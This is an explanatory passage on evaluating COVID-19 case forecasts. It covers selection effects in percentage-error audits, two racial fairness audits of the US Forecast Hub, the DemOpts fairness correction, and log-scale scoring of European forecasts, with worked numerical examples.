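They demonstrate this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and chance. Chance accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The extremist knows it too but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. A third forecaster always gives the long-run average.

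| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. Very high outcomes are usually due in part to chance, which nobody can forecast. When the outcome in this simulation is 3, the perfect forecast averages only 1. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When chance plays only a small part, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the highest outcomes.

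The same thing happens with counts. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains that if we select a large outcome, the forecast was typically too low. Whether an outcome is large depends on what is normal. Selling ten luxury cars in a day may be a small dealer's best result in a decade, so the forecast was probably too low. If a supermarket sells only ten bottles of orange juice, it has had a poor day, and the forecast was probably too high. Similarly, 100 cases are a severe outbreak in a small county but a quiet week in a very large one.

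Suppose the actual value is equally likely to be 25% below the forecast, equal to it, or 25% above it, and an auditor keeps only actual values of at least 100.

| Forecast | Possible actual values | Mean error, all values | Values kept | Mean error, values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60, 80, 100 | +4.4% | 100 | −20% |
| 120 | 90, 120, 150 | +4.4% | 120, 150 | −10% |
| 1,000 | 750, 1,000, 1,250 | +4.4% | all three | +4.4% |

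Without the filter, the mean error is slightly positive in each county because an error of the same number of cases is a larger percentage when the actual value is lower. The filter doesn't change the large county's mean error, but it makes the forecasts for the two smaller counties look too low.

Filtering can also create a difference between groups. If one group has equal numbers of all three kinds of county and another has only large counties, their mean errors after filtering are −4.4% and +4.4%. An auditor would find a gap of almost 9 percentage points, even though the forecasts for both groups were equally good.

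### How much the filter could explain

A rough model gives an idea of how large this effect might have been in the audit. Suppose that forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, and that about two thirds of actual values are between 0.70 and 1.42 times the forecast. Suppose also that the median county-week has 33 cases, and about two thirds of county-weeks have between 5 and 200. If both the case counts and the ratios of actual value to forecast are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the mean error after filtering is

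e^(s²/2) × Φ(−z − s²/v) / Φ(−z) − 1

Here s = 0.35 is the standard deviation of the log of the ratio, and v = 1.8 is the standard deviation of the log of the case count. The log of 100 is z = 0.61 standard deviations above the median, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

In this model, 27% of county-weeks reach 100 cases, as in the audit. Keeping only those county-weeks lowers the mean error by more than 8 points, from +6% to −2%. The filtered forecasts have a MAPE of 27% and a standard deviation of 35%, close to the ensemble's real figures.

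The filter could therefore make a forecaster with no tendency to forecast too low appear to have one, but not by as much as 10% or even 6%. It also explains little of the difference between the groups. If it kept 26% of county-weeks in White counties and 31% in Non-White counties, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the gap would be less than one percentage point. The gap could be larger if White counties had more weeks close to the threshold.

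In the results table, the Johns Hopkins and Virginia models have mean errors of 0% in White counties. Because the filter lowers the mean, their forecasts for all county-weeks probably ran too high on average.

Some of the underprediction was real. Lopez and colleagues found that teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling, and that most also forecast too few at the peaks. The filter kept small counties only when they had many cases, so it probably kept too many of the weeks in which forecasts ran low. The audit's averages combine this weakness with the effect of selecting high outcomes, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

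An auditor can avoid the problem by selecting forecasts on something known in advance. Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by the predicted value instead of the outcome, as do Lerch and colleagues. For this audit, that would mean keeping only county-weeks with a forecast of at least 100 cases. But this would remove the forecasts of zero, which may be the worst in the data, and each model would have a different set of county-weeks.

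Selecting by population avoids both difficulties. Lopez and colleagues did this in most of their county analyses, which used the 628 counties with more than about 93,000 residents. As in the COVID-LSTM study, the results then apply only to large counties.

### Neighbouring counties and successive weeks

The audit's significance tests treat every forecast as independent evidence. But a model that is too low for a county one week will often be too low the next, and neighbouring counties share outbreaks and reporting problems. Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble's scores tended to be similar in neighbouring states.

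This matters for the permutation test, which assumes that any forecast could equally well have had either label, whereas all the forecasts for a county have the same label. If the forecasts were independent, the ensemble's 4-point gap would have a standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) of about 0.4 points, and the gap would be ten times its standard error. If a county's forecasts all had the same error throughout the year, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the gap only 2.6 times as large, almost exactly at the 0.01 threshold.

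Successive weeks fall somewhere between these extremes, but similarities between neighbouring counties would weaken the evidence further. A better test would keep each county's forecasts together and shuffle the labels among whole counties. Shuffling them within states would also account for differences between states in outbreaks and reporting.

### One measure out of several

Gursoy and Kakadiaris advise auditors who have more than one plausible error measure to repeat the analysis with each and report all the results, but their own case study reports only percentage error.

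One alternative they list, half the symmetric percentage error with its sign kept, would not have required them to remove every low count. A forecast of double the actual value would have an error of +33% and one of half the actual value −33%, so very high forecasts would have less influence. In weeks with no cases, however, every positive forecast would have the same error.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris also suggest that a measure based on how officials use the forecasts might be more appropriate. For a health department sending out vaccine doses, that could be the error counted in people. They describe the case study as motivation for future studies rather than conclusive evidence. Anyone repeating the study could start by checking the forecasts against the Johns Hopkins counts and choosing counties by population.

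## A second fairness audit, using error per resident

Abrar and colleagues did check the Forecast Hub against the Johns Hopkins counts. Their audit covers 36 models and 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022 and divides each error by the county's population instead of its number of cases. Every county has residents, so the audit can include weeks with no cases and needs no minimum case count.

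### How pinball loss works

Teams in the Forecast Hub submitted seven quantiles for each county and week, from 2.5% to 97.5%. Each team estimated a 90% chance that cases would be at or below its 90% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median.

Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile τ (tau), a forecast F and an actual value A, it is

τ × (A − F) if A is at least F

(1 − τ) × (F − A) if A is below F

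Suppose a team's 90% quantile is 200 cases. If the county has 250 cases, the loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45. If it has 150 cases, the loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The first loss is nine times as large because a count above the 90% quantile should be rare. With these weights, a team minimizes its expected loss by reporting the quantile it believes in.

The audit averages the losses for all seven quantiles. Here is an example for a county that turns out to have 150 cases:

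| Quantile | Forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 0.025 × 110 = 2.75 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 |
| 25% | 80 | 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| 75% | 130 | 0.75 × 20 = 15 |
| 90% | 170 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| 97.5% | 220 | 0.025 × 70 = 1.75 |

The average is 73 / 7 = 10.4. If the county has 50,000 residents, that is 0.21 per 1,000 residents.

A team that gave 100 for every quantile would have a loss of 25, half its absolute error of 50 cases. The loss is half the absolute error for any forecast without a spread, because the seven rates average one half in both directions. Like the MAE, pinball loss is measured in cases and tends to be larger in large counties. It also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

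(The formula printed in the audit has a reversed sign for counts above the forecast, which would make those losses negative. This is presumably a misprint.)

### The regression and its multipliers

Most counties did not publish complete case counts by race, so nobody can calculate separate forecast errors for the Hispanic and White residents of a county. Abrar and colleagues instead used a regression to relate each county's loss to the make-up of its population:

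√(loss per resident) ≈ e^(a + b₁ × Hispanic share + b₂ × Black share + b₃ × Asian share + adjustments)

The regression adjusts for the state, the share of residents aged 65 or over, the prevalence of several illnesses, the type of model, whether it used data on people's movements, how far ahead it forecast and the phase of the pandemic. A second regression replaces the racial shares with three levels of urbanization.

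Abrar and colleagues took the square root and removed the highest 1% of losses because a few losses were extremely large. Removing those losses selects forecasts by their outcome and probably excludes some of the most severe outbreaks.

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier for the square root of the loss. A multiplier of 1.1 means that the square root is 10% higher. Squaring the multiplier gives a rough multiplier for the loss itself.

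| Comparison | Multiplier on the square root | Rough multiplier on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | 1.216 | 1.48 |
| Black share | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| Asian share | 0.515 | 0.27 |
| Small and medium metropolitan counties, against large metropolitan ones | 1.027 | 1.05 |
| Least urban counties, against large metropolitan ones | 1.065 | 1.13 |

The racial comparisons are with everyone who is not Hispanic, Black or Asian, although the stated reference group is White residents. This is because the regression also leaves out the shares of Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race.

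### One percentage point or a hundred

Abrar and colleagues are almost certainly wrong to interpret the first multiplier as a 21.6% increase in error for every 1% increase in a county's Hispanic population. If they were right, raising the Hispanic share by ten percentage points would multiply the square root of the loss by 1.216¹⁰, or about 7, and the loss by about 50. The same increase in the Asian share would divide the square root of the loss by more than 700.

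The figures make sense if the regression measures shares from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100. A multiplier of 1.216 then compares a county with no Hispanic residents to one where everyone is Hispanic. One more percentage point raises the square root of the loss by 0.2% and the loss by 0.4%.

An earlier version of the audit supports this interpretation. *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub’s Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1% increase in Hispanic population adds 0.0003 to the loss per resident. The average difference in that loss between majority-Hispanic and majority-White counties was 0.000066. One percentage point can hardly add more than four times the gap between two groups of counties whose Hispanic shares differ by tens of points.

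The Asian multiplier is the hardest to use. The average county is 1.5% Asian, and only a third of counties are more than 1% Asian, so a wholly Asian county lies far outside the data. Compared with a county that is 1% Asian, the multiplier implies a loss about 11% lower in a county that is 10% Asian and about 73% lower in a wholly Asian one.

The audit describes all these differences as statistically significant but, like the first audit, treats its 1.5 million observations, about 500 per county, as independent. If a county's observations all deviated from the average in the same way, the standard errors would be about 22 times as large. The Hispanic coefficient would fall from 64 standard errors to 2.9, the Asian one from 45 to 2.0 and the Black one from 7 to 0.3. The correct standard errors lie between these two extremes, so the Hispanic result is fairly secure, while the small advantage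 for Black residents may be due to chance.

### Smaller counties and longer forecasts

Chance may also explain part of the urban gap, because random variation in case counts, like that in population estimates, is larger relative to population in small counties. If cases occur independently and average two per 1,000 residents, the typical random error is about 0.45 per 1,000 in a county of 10,000 people and 0.045 per 1,000 in a county of a million.

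The least urban counties had a 13.3% higher square root of loss than large metropolitan ones at one week ahead, but only 2.0% higher at four weeks. We would expect the gap to shrink like this if chance were part of the cause, because a forecaster's mistakes about the course of an epidemic grow with the horizon, and random variation then makes up a smaller part of the error. Abrar and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, such as poorer data and less access to testing, which could also be true.

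The Hispanic gap shrank with the horizon too, from 29.8% at one week to 16.8% at four.

The 2024 and 2025 versions differ on which kinds of model are fairest. Neural networks have the largest gaps between majority-Hispanic counties and others in the 2024 version, but are among the most balanced models in the 2025 version. The 2024 version subtracts one group's loss from another's, while the 2025 version compares ratios. If a model has losses of 10 and 13 in two groups, and a less accurate model has losses of 20 and 25, the second model has the larger difference but the smaller ratio. The 2025 version also makes more adjustments, so the reversal may have more than one cause.

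### Error per resident and incidence

If N is a county's population, then

|F − A| / N = (|F − A| / A) × (A / N)

The error per resident equals the absolute percentage error multiplied by incidence, the number of cases per resident. Likewise, the pinball loss per resident equals the pinball loss per case multiplied by incidence. These equations hold only when there is at least one case, but the error per resident is defined even when there are none.

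A county with higher incidence therefore has a larger error per resident at the same percentage error. Suppose two counties have forecasts that are both 20% too low:

| | County C | County D | County D, better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual cases | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases per 1,000 residents | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast | 160 | 80 | 88 |
| Absolute error | 40 | 20 | 12 |
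| Percentage error | −20% | −20% | −12% |
| Absolute error per 1,000 residents | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An auditor who counts cases will find that County C has the worse forecast. The two forecasts are equally bad by percentage error, and County D's is two and a half times worse by error per resident. Even after County D's forecast improves to an error of −12%, its error per resident is higher than County C's.

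If the pinball loss were the same share of cases everywhere, the Hispanic multiplier of 1.48 on the loss would mean that incidence was 48% higher in a wholly Hispanic county than in an otherwise similar county with no Hispanic residents. Abrar and colleagues mention in their introduction that infection rates differed between racial and ethnic groups. But to explain the higher errors in Hispanic counties, they suggest poor data, more complex patterns of spread and limited access to health care and testing, not higher incidence.

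The adjustments for state and phase remove some of the differences in incidence. The state adjustment accounts for states that had more cases throughout, and the phase adjustment accounts for national waves. Neither accounts for a county that had more cases than its neighbours, or for a wave that hit only some states.

Abrar and colleagues could separate the two explanations by adding half the logarithm of incidence to the regression, with a fixed coefficient of 1. The multipliers would then describe the loss as a share of cases. But they would have to leave out or adjust observations with no cases, a problem that dividing by population avoided.

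### How the gaps changed during the pandemic

Abrar and colleagues also divide the period into seven phases, using the peaks and troughs in national cases. The second column shows how the square root of the loss changed over time, and the others show the gap associated with each group's share of the population going from 0% to 100%.

| Phase | Square root of loss, phase 0 = 1 | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
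|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +102% | +113% | −86% |
| 1 (peak) | 1.45 | +37% | −7% | −71% |
| 2 | 0.89 | +11% | −16% | +20% |
| 3 (peak) | 1.29 | +16% | +15% | −89% |
| 4 (peak) | 1.55 | −8% | −43% | −14% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0% | −20% | +387% |
| 6 | 1.15 | +12% | +13% | −55% |

The three phases with peaks in cases have the three highest losses, as we would expect from the identity. But cases are also harder to forecast around a peak, so high incidence may not be the only reason.

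The gaps between groups change too much for a fixed flaw in the models to be the main cause. For Black residents, the gap went from +113% in phase 1 to −43% in phase 4. Abrar and colleagues attribute the large early gaps to problems with data collection and testing, and to how little past data the teams had. That explanation is plausible for phase 1 but does not account for the later reversals.

Changes in where the virus was spreading could explain both. The first phase began in July 2020, during a wave that was worst in the South and Southwest, where many Black and Hispanic Americans live. Later waves hit other regions harder. To test this, an auditor would need each group's incidence in each phase.

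### When the case counts change

An experiment by Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods on the Fairness of COVID-19*, also shows the effect of case counts on error per resident. Official counts missed many infections, especially in early 2020. One correction method estimates infections from later deaths. If 2% of infected people die, for example, 10 deaths imply 500 infections.

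Smolyak and colleagues trained simple forecasting models on official counts and on counts corrected in this way, and tested each model against the kind of data it was trained on. The correction almost always increased the number of cases, and the loss per resident rose in nearly every group and at nearly every horizon. This rise does not necessarily mean that the models became less skilful, because they were forecasting larger numbers.

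Undercounting infections lowers the error per resident. Suppose a county reports only half of its infections, and forecasters predict the reported number. Halving both the forecast and the reported number halves the error per resident but leaves the percentage error unchanged. A community with too little testing could therefore appear to have unusually good forecasts.

Abrar and colleagues note that Latino communities and rural areas had less access to testing. If so, undercounting infections there would make the errors per resident look smaller. The gaps measured in infections could be larger than the audit's figures.

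### The case for dividing by population

Smolyak and colleagues give the clearest reason for dividing by population, which is that an error of 100 cases has very different implications in a county of ten thousand people and in one of ten million. Hospital beds, nurses and vaccine doses are roughly proportional to population. A hundred unexpected patients could overwhelm a small county's only hospital, whether the forecast was for 50 patients or 500.

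From this point of view, it makes sense for error per resident to depend on incidence. County D faces a larger surprise for its size than County C, even if both forecasts are 20% too low. Error per resident is therefore a reasonable measure of which communities suffer most from forecast errors. But it is a poor measure of whether forecasters did a worse job for some communities, because it mixes forecast quality with outbreak severity.

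Dividing by population has two further advantages. The auditor knows the population before the week begins, so the divisor does not depend on the outcome. Unlike the MAPE, error per resident also gives forecasters no reason to aim low.

### Comparing the two audits

The percentage-error audit found that forecasts ran lower in White counties and that errors were usually more spread out in Non-White ones. The second audit found larger errors per resident where more residents are Hispanic, much smaller errors where more are Asian, and almost no difference where more are Black.

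These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Pinball loss has no sign, so the second audit cannot show whether forecasts ran low in White counties. The first audit found that the overall size of the errors was slightly larger in Non-White counties for most models, which agrees with the second audit's result for Hispanic residents. The first audit's Non-White group combines Hispanic, Black and Asian communities, so differences between them could cancel out.

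The two audits also differ in much more than the divisor:

| | Percentage-error audit | Error-per-resident audit |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor | reported cases | residents |
| Period | 2021 | July 2020 to October 2022 |
| Models | 5, tested separately | 36, analysed together |
| Actual values | New York Times | Johns Hopkins University |
| Groups | White and Non-White counties | share of each group in the county |
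| Excluded forecasts | fewer than 100 cases | highest 1% of losses |
| Error | signed, one number per forecast | unsigned, seven quantiles |
| Adjustments | none | state, age, health, model and period |

The choice of period alone could change the result, because the first audit left out 2020, when the second found its largest gaps for Hispanic and Black residents. The audits also excluded different kinds of data. One dropped most weeks with low case counts, and the other dropped the largest errors per resident, which are more likely in weeks with many cases.

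To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the measure, a researcher would have to score the same forecasts by both percentage error and error per resident, using the same county-weeks and groups.

### Training a model to equalise errors

Measuring a gap per resident matters in practice if someone then tries to close it. *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) presents DemOpts, a method that changes how a neural network learns so that its errors become more similar across racial and ethnic groups. Most of the team also worked on the Forecast Hub audit.

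A neural network learns by making forecasts, calculating a loss and adjusting itself to reduce that loss. DemOpts adds two steps. After calculating the pinball loss for a batch of forecasts, it fits a regression of the loss on each county's racial and ethnic shares. It then increases the loss wherever the regression finds a statistically significant association:

adjusted loss = loss × (1 + |β₁| × share₁ + |β₂| × share₂ + …)

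Here β (beta) is the regression coefficient for a group, and the sum includes only groups with statistically significant coefficients. The published paper uses a p-value threshold of 0.005, while an earlier version, *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024), uses 0.05.

Suppose a county is 30% Hispanic and 40% Black, its loss is 20, and the coefficients are 0.5 for Hispanic share and −0.25 for Black share. The adjusted loss is 20 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 25. The negative coefficient means that forecasts were better where more residents were Black, but the formula uses its absolute value, so it still increases the loss.

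How strongly DemOpts adjusts the loss for fairness also depends on the units its users choose. If they count cases in thousands, the loss and the coefficients both become a thousand times smaller. A coefficient of 500 becomes 0.5, and for a county with a 30% share, the factor in brackets falls from 151 to 1.15. The adjusted loss therefore shrinks by more than the change of units alone would cause.

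As written, the formula also uses losses measured in number of cases, without dividing by population. Large cities have large losses and often large Asian and Hispanic populations, so the regression may partly reflect county size. Awasthi and colleagues divide by population only later, when they judge the results.

### Worse forecasts for every group

Awasthi and colleagues trained the network on 207 days of 2020 and tested it on the next 49 days, in October and November. They labeled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group and averaged the loss per 1,000 residents over the counties in each group.

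| Largest group | Counties | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, DemOpts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.482 | 1.741 | 261% |
| Black | 127 | 0.600 | 1.015 | 69% |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.784 | 3.597 | 29% |
| White | 2,825 | 2.546 | 3.192 | 25% |

(These figures are probably totals for the test period rather than daily averages. The United States reported roughly 0.35 cases per 1,000 residents a day in those weeks, so even a forecast of zero every day would have a daily loss of only about 0.17.)

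The losses rose in all four groups, and by 26% in the average county. Before the correction, Asian and Black counties had by far the lowest losses, and DemOpts brought their losses closer to those of White counties mainly by making their forecasts worse. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they still conclude that DemOpts produces fairer forecasts than the three other methods they tested.

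The audit's main evidence is the ratio of each group's loss to that of White counties, where 1 means equality. The ratio rose from 0.19 to 0.55 for Asian counties and from 0.24 to 0.32 for Black counties. For Hispanic counties, it moved slightly away from equality, from 1.09 to 1.13.

Subtracting the losses gives a less favourable result. The gap between Black and White counties widened from 1.95 to 2.18 per 1,000 residents, and the gap between Hispanic and White counties widened from 0.24 to 0.41. Only the gap between Asian and White counties narrowed, from 2.06 to 1.45. Awasthi and colleagues report that this gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only six Asian counties, even a large difference can easily fail to reach significance.

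One of the rival methods nearly equalised the losses of Hispanic and White counties, with a ratio of 0.997. It too did so by raising both losses, by 6% in Hispanic counties and 16% in White ones.

### What if incidence differed between the groups?

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the original gaps came from biased data on cases and people's movements. They do not report incidence for each group in the test weeks, although differences in incidence could explain much of the pattern. In October and November 2020, the epidemic was at its worst in the Upper Midwest, where most counties are predominantly White.

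Before the correction, the loss per resident in White counties was 4.2 times that in Black counties. If White counties also had 4.2 times as many cases per resident, the loss was the same share of cases in both groups, and there was no gap in relative accuracy to correct. A smaller difference in cases per resident would explain only part of the difference in loss. The New York Times case counts used in the study are public, so other researchers can calculate the cases per resident for each group.

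When incidence differs between groups, forecasts cannot have both equal errors per resident and equal errors as a share of cases. If White counties did have 4.2 times the incidence, the two groups' errors as a share of cases would have been equal before DemOpts and about 35% larger for Black counties than for White ones after it. The study would still have reported an improvement in fairness, because the ratio of losses per resident would have moved closer to 1.

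The loss of accuracy does not depend on the divisor in the same way. Both versions of the network forecast the same cases for the same residents, so if a county's error per resident rose by 69%, its error as a share of cases also rose by 69%.

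## European COVID-19 forecasts scored on a logarithmic scale

An auditor can take the logarithm of both the forecast and the actual value before calculating the error, instead of dividing errors by cases or residents. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) did this with forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered whole countries and was a counterpart of the US hub. They scored the same forecasts in raw counts and in logarithms, so any difference between the two sets of results comes from the scale.

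### The weighted interval score

Both hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which is twice the average pinball loss over a forecast's quantiles. The doubling makes the WIS of a forecast with no spread equal to its absolute error.

The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number. The 25% and 75% quantiles are the ends of an interval that should contain the actual value half the time, and the other quantiles pair up in the same way. For an interval from l to u that should miss the actual value A with probability α,

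interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from A to the interval

The distance is zero when A lies inside the interval. With K intervals and a median forecast m,

WIS = [½ × |m − A| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Here is the calculation for the earlier forecast with seven quantiles, in a county that turned out to have 150 cases:

| Part of the forecast | Range | Width | Penalty for missing 150 | Weight | Contribution |
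|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 40 to 220 | 180 | 0 | 0.025 | 4.5 |
| 80% interval | 60 to 170 | 110 | 0 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 130 | 50 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 0.25 | 32.5 |
| Median | 100 | none | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |

The WIS is 73 / 3.5 = 20.9 cases. The widths of the intervals account for 8.0 of this, and the remaining 12.9 is the penalty for forecasting too low.

Like pinball loss, the WIS tends to be higher where counts are higher, even for a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every outcome. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that forecaster's expected score is about σ/√π, or 0.56σ, and σ usually grows with the number of cases.

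In the European data, the average weighted interval score (WIS) was 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths. If equal numbers of both were averaged together, cases would make up 99.8% of the total. Large countries and epidemic peaks dominate an average in the same way. A 20% error is 200,000 cases in a week with a million cases and 2,000 in a week with 10,000, so one peak week counts as much as a hundred quiet ones.

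### How log error works

The log error of a forecast F is

log error = ln(F / A) = ln F − ln A

The table compares it with other measures when the actual value is 100.

| Forecast | Error in cases | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −50% | −66.7% | −0.693 |
| 90 | −10 | −10% | −10.5% | −0.105 |
| 110 | +10 | +10% | +9.5% | +0.095 |
| 200 | +100 | +100% | +66.7% | +0.693 |

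Log error is close to percentage error when the error is small, because ln(1 + x) is approximately x for x near zero, but the two differ more as errors grow. Unlike percentage error, log error is the same size for forecasts of half and double the actual value.

Bosse and colleagues note that the symmetric percentage error stays closest to the log error, even when the forecast and actual value differ by a factor of two or three. For very bad forecasts, the symmetric error levels off near 200%, while the log error keeps growing. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 10,000 and 1,000,000 have symmetric errors of 196% and almost 200%, but log errors of 4.6 and 9.2.

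Log error also removes the incentive to aim low. In the earlier example of a county with equal chances of 50 and 200 cases, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error was 50. In *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, a guide to scoring software, Bosse (2025) gives the general rule that expected absolute percentage error is lowest at the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each outcome A is divided by A and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the reweighted distribution gives 50 cases a probability of 80% and 200 cases a probability of 20%, so its median is 50. The expected absolute log error is 0.69 for every forecast from 50 to 200. In general, it is lowest at the ordinary median, as is the expected absolute error in cases.

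The same holds for the other quantiles. Taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order, so the logarithm of a 90% quantile is the 90% quantile of the logarithms. The WIS is therefore proper on either scale, meaning that a team gets its best expected score by reporting the quantiles it believes in.

Bosse and colleagues warn that two similar procedures can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. One is to divide by the later actual value, as percentage error does. The other is to calculate the weighted interval score in raw counts and then take its logarithm. In a simulation of the second procedure, the true standard deviation was 1 on the log scale, but a forecaster did best by reporting 0.9, so the score rewarded overconfidence.

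### Three reasons to use logarithms

Bosse and colleagues argue that the weighted interval score (WIS) of logged values is a probabilistic form of relative error. Case forecasts in the European data had an average score of 0.27, the same as a single-number forecast that is 31% too high or 24% too low.

Their second reason is that log error measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth of the epidemic. If cases grow at an average rate r for t weeks,

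cases after t weeks = cases now × e^(rt)

If a forecaster knows the current number of cases but expects a growth rate of q when the true rate is r, the log error after t weeks is (q − r) × t. For example, a country with 1,000 cases and a true growth rate of 0.2 a week will have 1,492 cases after two weeks. Forecasts that assume rates of 0.1 and 0.3 will give 1,221 and 1,822. Their log errors are −0.2 and +0.2, but the first is 270 cases too low and the second is 330 too high. Scoring raw counts therefore penalises an overestimate of growth more than an equal underestimate.

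This link to growth depends on an accurate starting count. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) found that the first reports of German hospitalizations for severe respiratory infections included on average about 75% of the eventual number. A forecaster who started from a count that was 75% complete and predicted the growth rate perfectly would still have a log error of ln 0.75, or −0.29.

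The third reason is that logarithms can make the variance of the outcomes, and so the expected score, similar for large and small counts.

### When to use the logarithm or the square root

Statisticians call a function that evens out variance in this way a variance-stabilising transformation. Which one works depends on how the standard deviation σ of a count Y grows with its average μ. For a smooth function g and outcomes close to the average,

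g(Y) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ) × (Y − μ)

The slope g′(μ) stretches or shrinks the deviations, so the standard deviation of g(Y) is about g′(μ) × σ.

The slope of ln μ is 1/μ, so taking the logarithm changes the standard deviation from σ to approximately σ/μ. This ratio is constant if the variance is proportional to μ².

The slope of √μ is 1/(2√μ), so taking the square root changes the standard deviation from σ to σ/(2√μ). The result is constant if the variance is proportional to μ, as it is when cases occur independently.

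| Source of variation | Average count | Standard deviation | After taking logarithms | After taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Independent cases | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 20% of the average | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 20% of the average | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 10 |

Epidemic counts usually combine variation from independent cases with variation proportional to the average count. One of the simulations by Bosse and colleagues uses a variance of μ + μ²/10, where μ is the average count. The first term, from independent cases, is half the variance at an average of 10 cases but only 0.1% at 10,000. The logarithm therefore works well for large counts and less well for small ones.

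To find out which pattern the European forecasts followed, they fitted the equation

WIS = constant × (median forecast)^β

A β of 1 would favour the logarithm, and a β of 0.5 would favour the square root. The estimates for cases and deaths, one to four weeks ahead, were all between 0.83 and 0.89, which is closer to the logarithm. According to the regressions for cases two weeks ahead, the WIS in raw counts is about 3,200 times as high for a median forecast of 100,000 as for a median forecast of 10. This ratio falls to 35 after taking square roots and to about one half after taking logarithms, so the logarithm slightly overcorrects and gives small counts somewhat more weight than large ones.

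### How the rankings changed

Bosse and colleagues used forecasts of weekly cases and deaths that teams submitted between March 2021 and December 2022. The data covered 32 countries and 92 weeks, and each forecast had 23 quantiles. They kept the seven models that forecast both cases and deaths, up to four weeks ahead, for all 32 countries on at least 46 dates. Most of the published results are for forecasts made two weeks ahead.

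The analysis excluded about 13% of the actual values, mainly because the hub had marked them as anomalies. It also excluded up to 0.2% of each model's forecasts for being wildly wrong, though the paper says a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Excluding them probably hides part of the difference between the scales. If a country had 62,000 cases, about the average in the data, a forecast a thousand times too high would have an error of about 62 million, or 3,900 times the average WIS for cases. On the log scale, its error would be 6.9, only about 26 times the average.

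The two scales mostly ranked the models similarly for a single country and week. The rankings differed considerably when scores were averaged over many countries and weeks, and the two scales agreed less at longer forecast horizons. This suggests that the differences came mainly from how much weight each country and week had in the average, rather than from how the scales ranked individual forecasts.

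The hub's ensemble was the best model on both scales, for both cases and deaths. Switching to the log scale changed the case results most for the ILM-EKF model and the hub's baseline, which repeats the latest count. ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because its large overestimates counted for less. The baseline did worse because its wide intervals often reached down to zero.

Scores calculated from raw counts rose and fell with the number of cases and were strongly influenced by forecasts that missed a peak. On the log scale, scores were more even across countries, and forecasts that missed the start of a new wave had more influence. For example, the forecasts for Germany in July 2021 failed to predict a rise from a low level, but this error barely affected the raw score.

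An invented example shows how the order of two mistakes can reverse:

| Mistake | Forecast | Actual value | Error in cases | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the fall after a peak | 1,100,000 | 700,000 | +400,000 | +0.45 |
| Missing the start of a wave | 10,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 | −0.69 |

The first mistake is 40 times as large as the second in cases, but only about two thirds as large on the log scale.

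### The constant added before taking logarithms

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and actual value. They describe this choice as partly a convention. The constant matters little for counts above five times its size and hardly at all for counts above fifty times its size, but it can decide the result for smaller ones. These are the absolute log errors of three forecasts with different constants:

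| Constant | Forecast 3, actual 0 | Forecast 300, actual 0 | Forecast 3,000, actual 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.01 | 12.61 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 5.71 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.43 | 0.690 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.123 |

If the constant added to the counts before taking logarithms is 0.001, forecasting three cases in a country with none counts more than eleven times as much as forecasting 3,000 in a country with 1,500. If the constant is 10, the first error counts less than half as much as the second. If it is 10,000, the log errors are nearly proportional to the errors in cases, which defeats the purpose of taking logarithms.

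The European data show the same pattern. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries had the largest scores. With a constant ten times the median count, or about 100,000 for cases, the scores by country closely resembled those calculated from raw counts.

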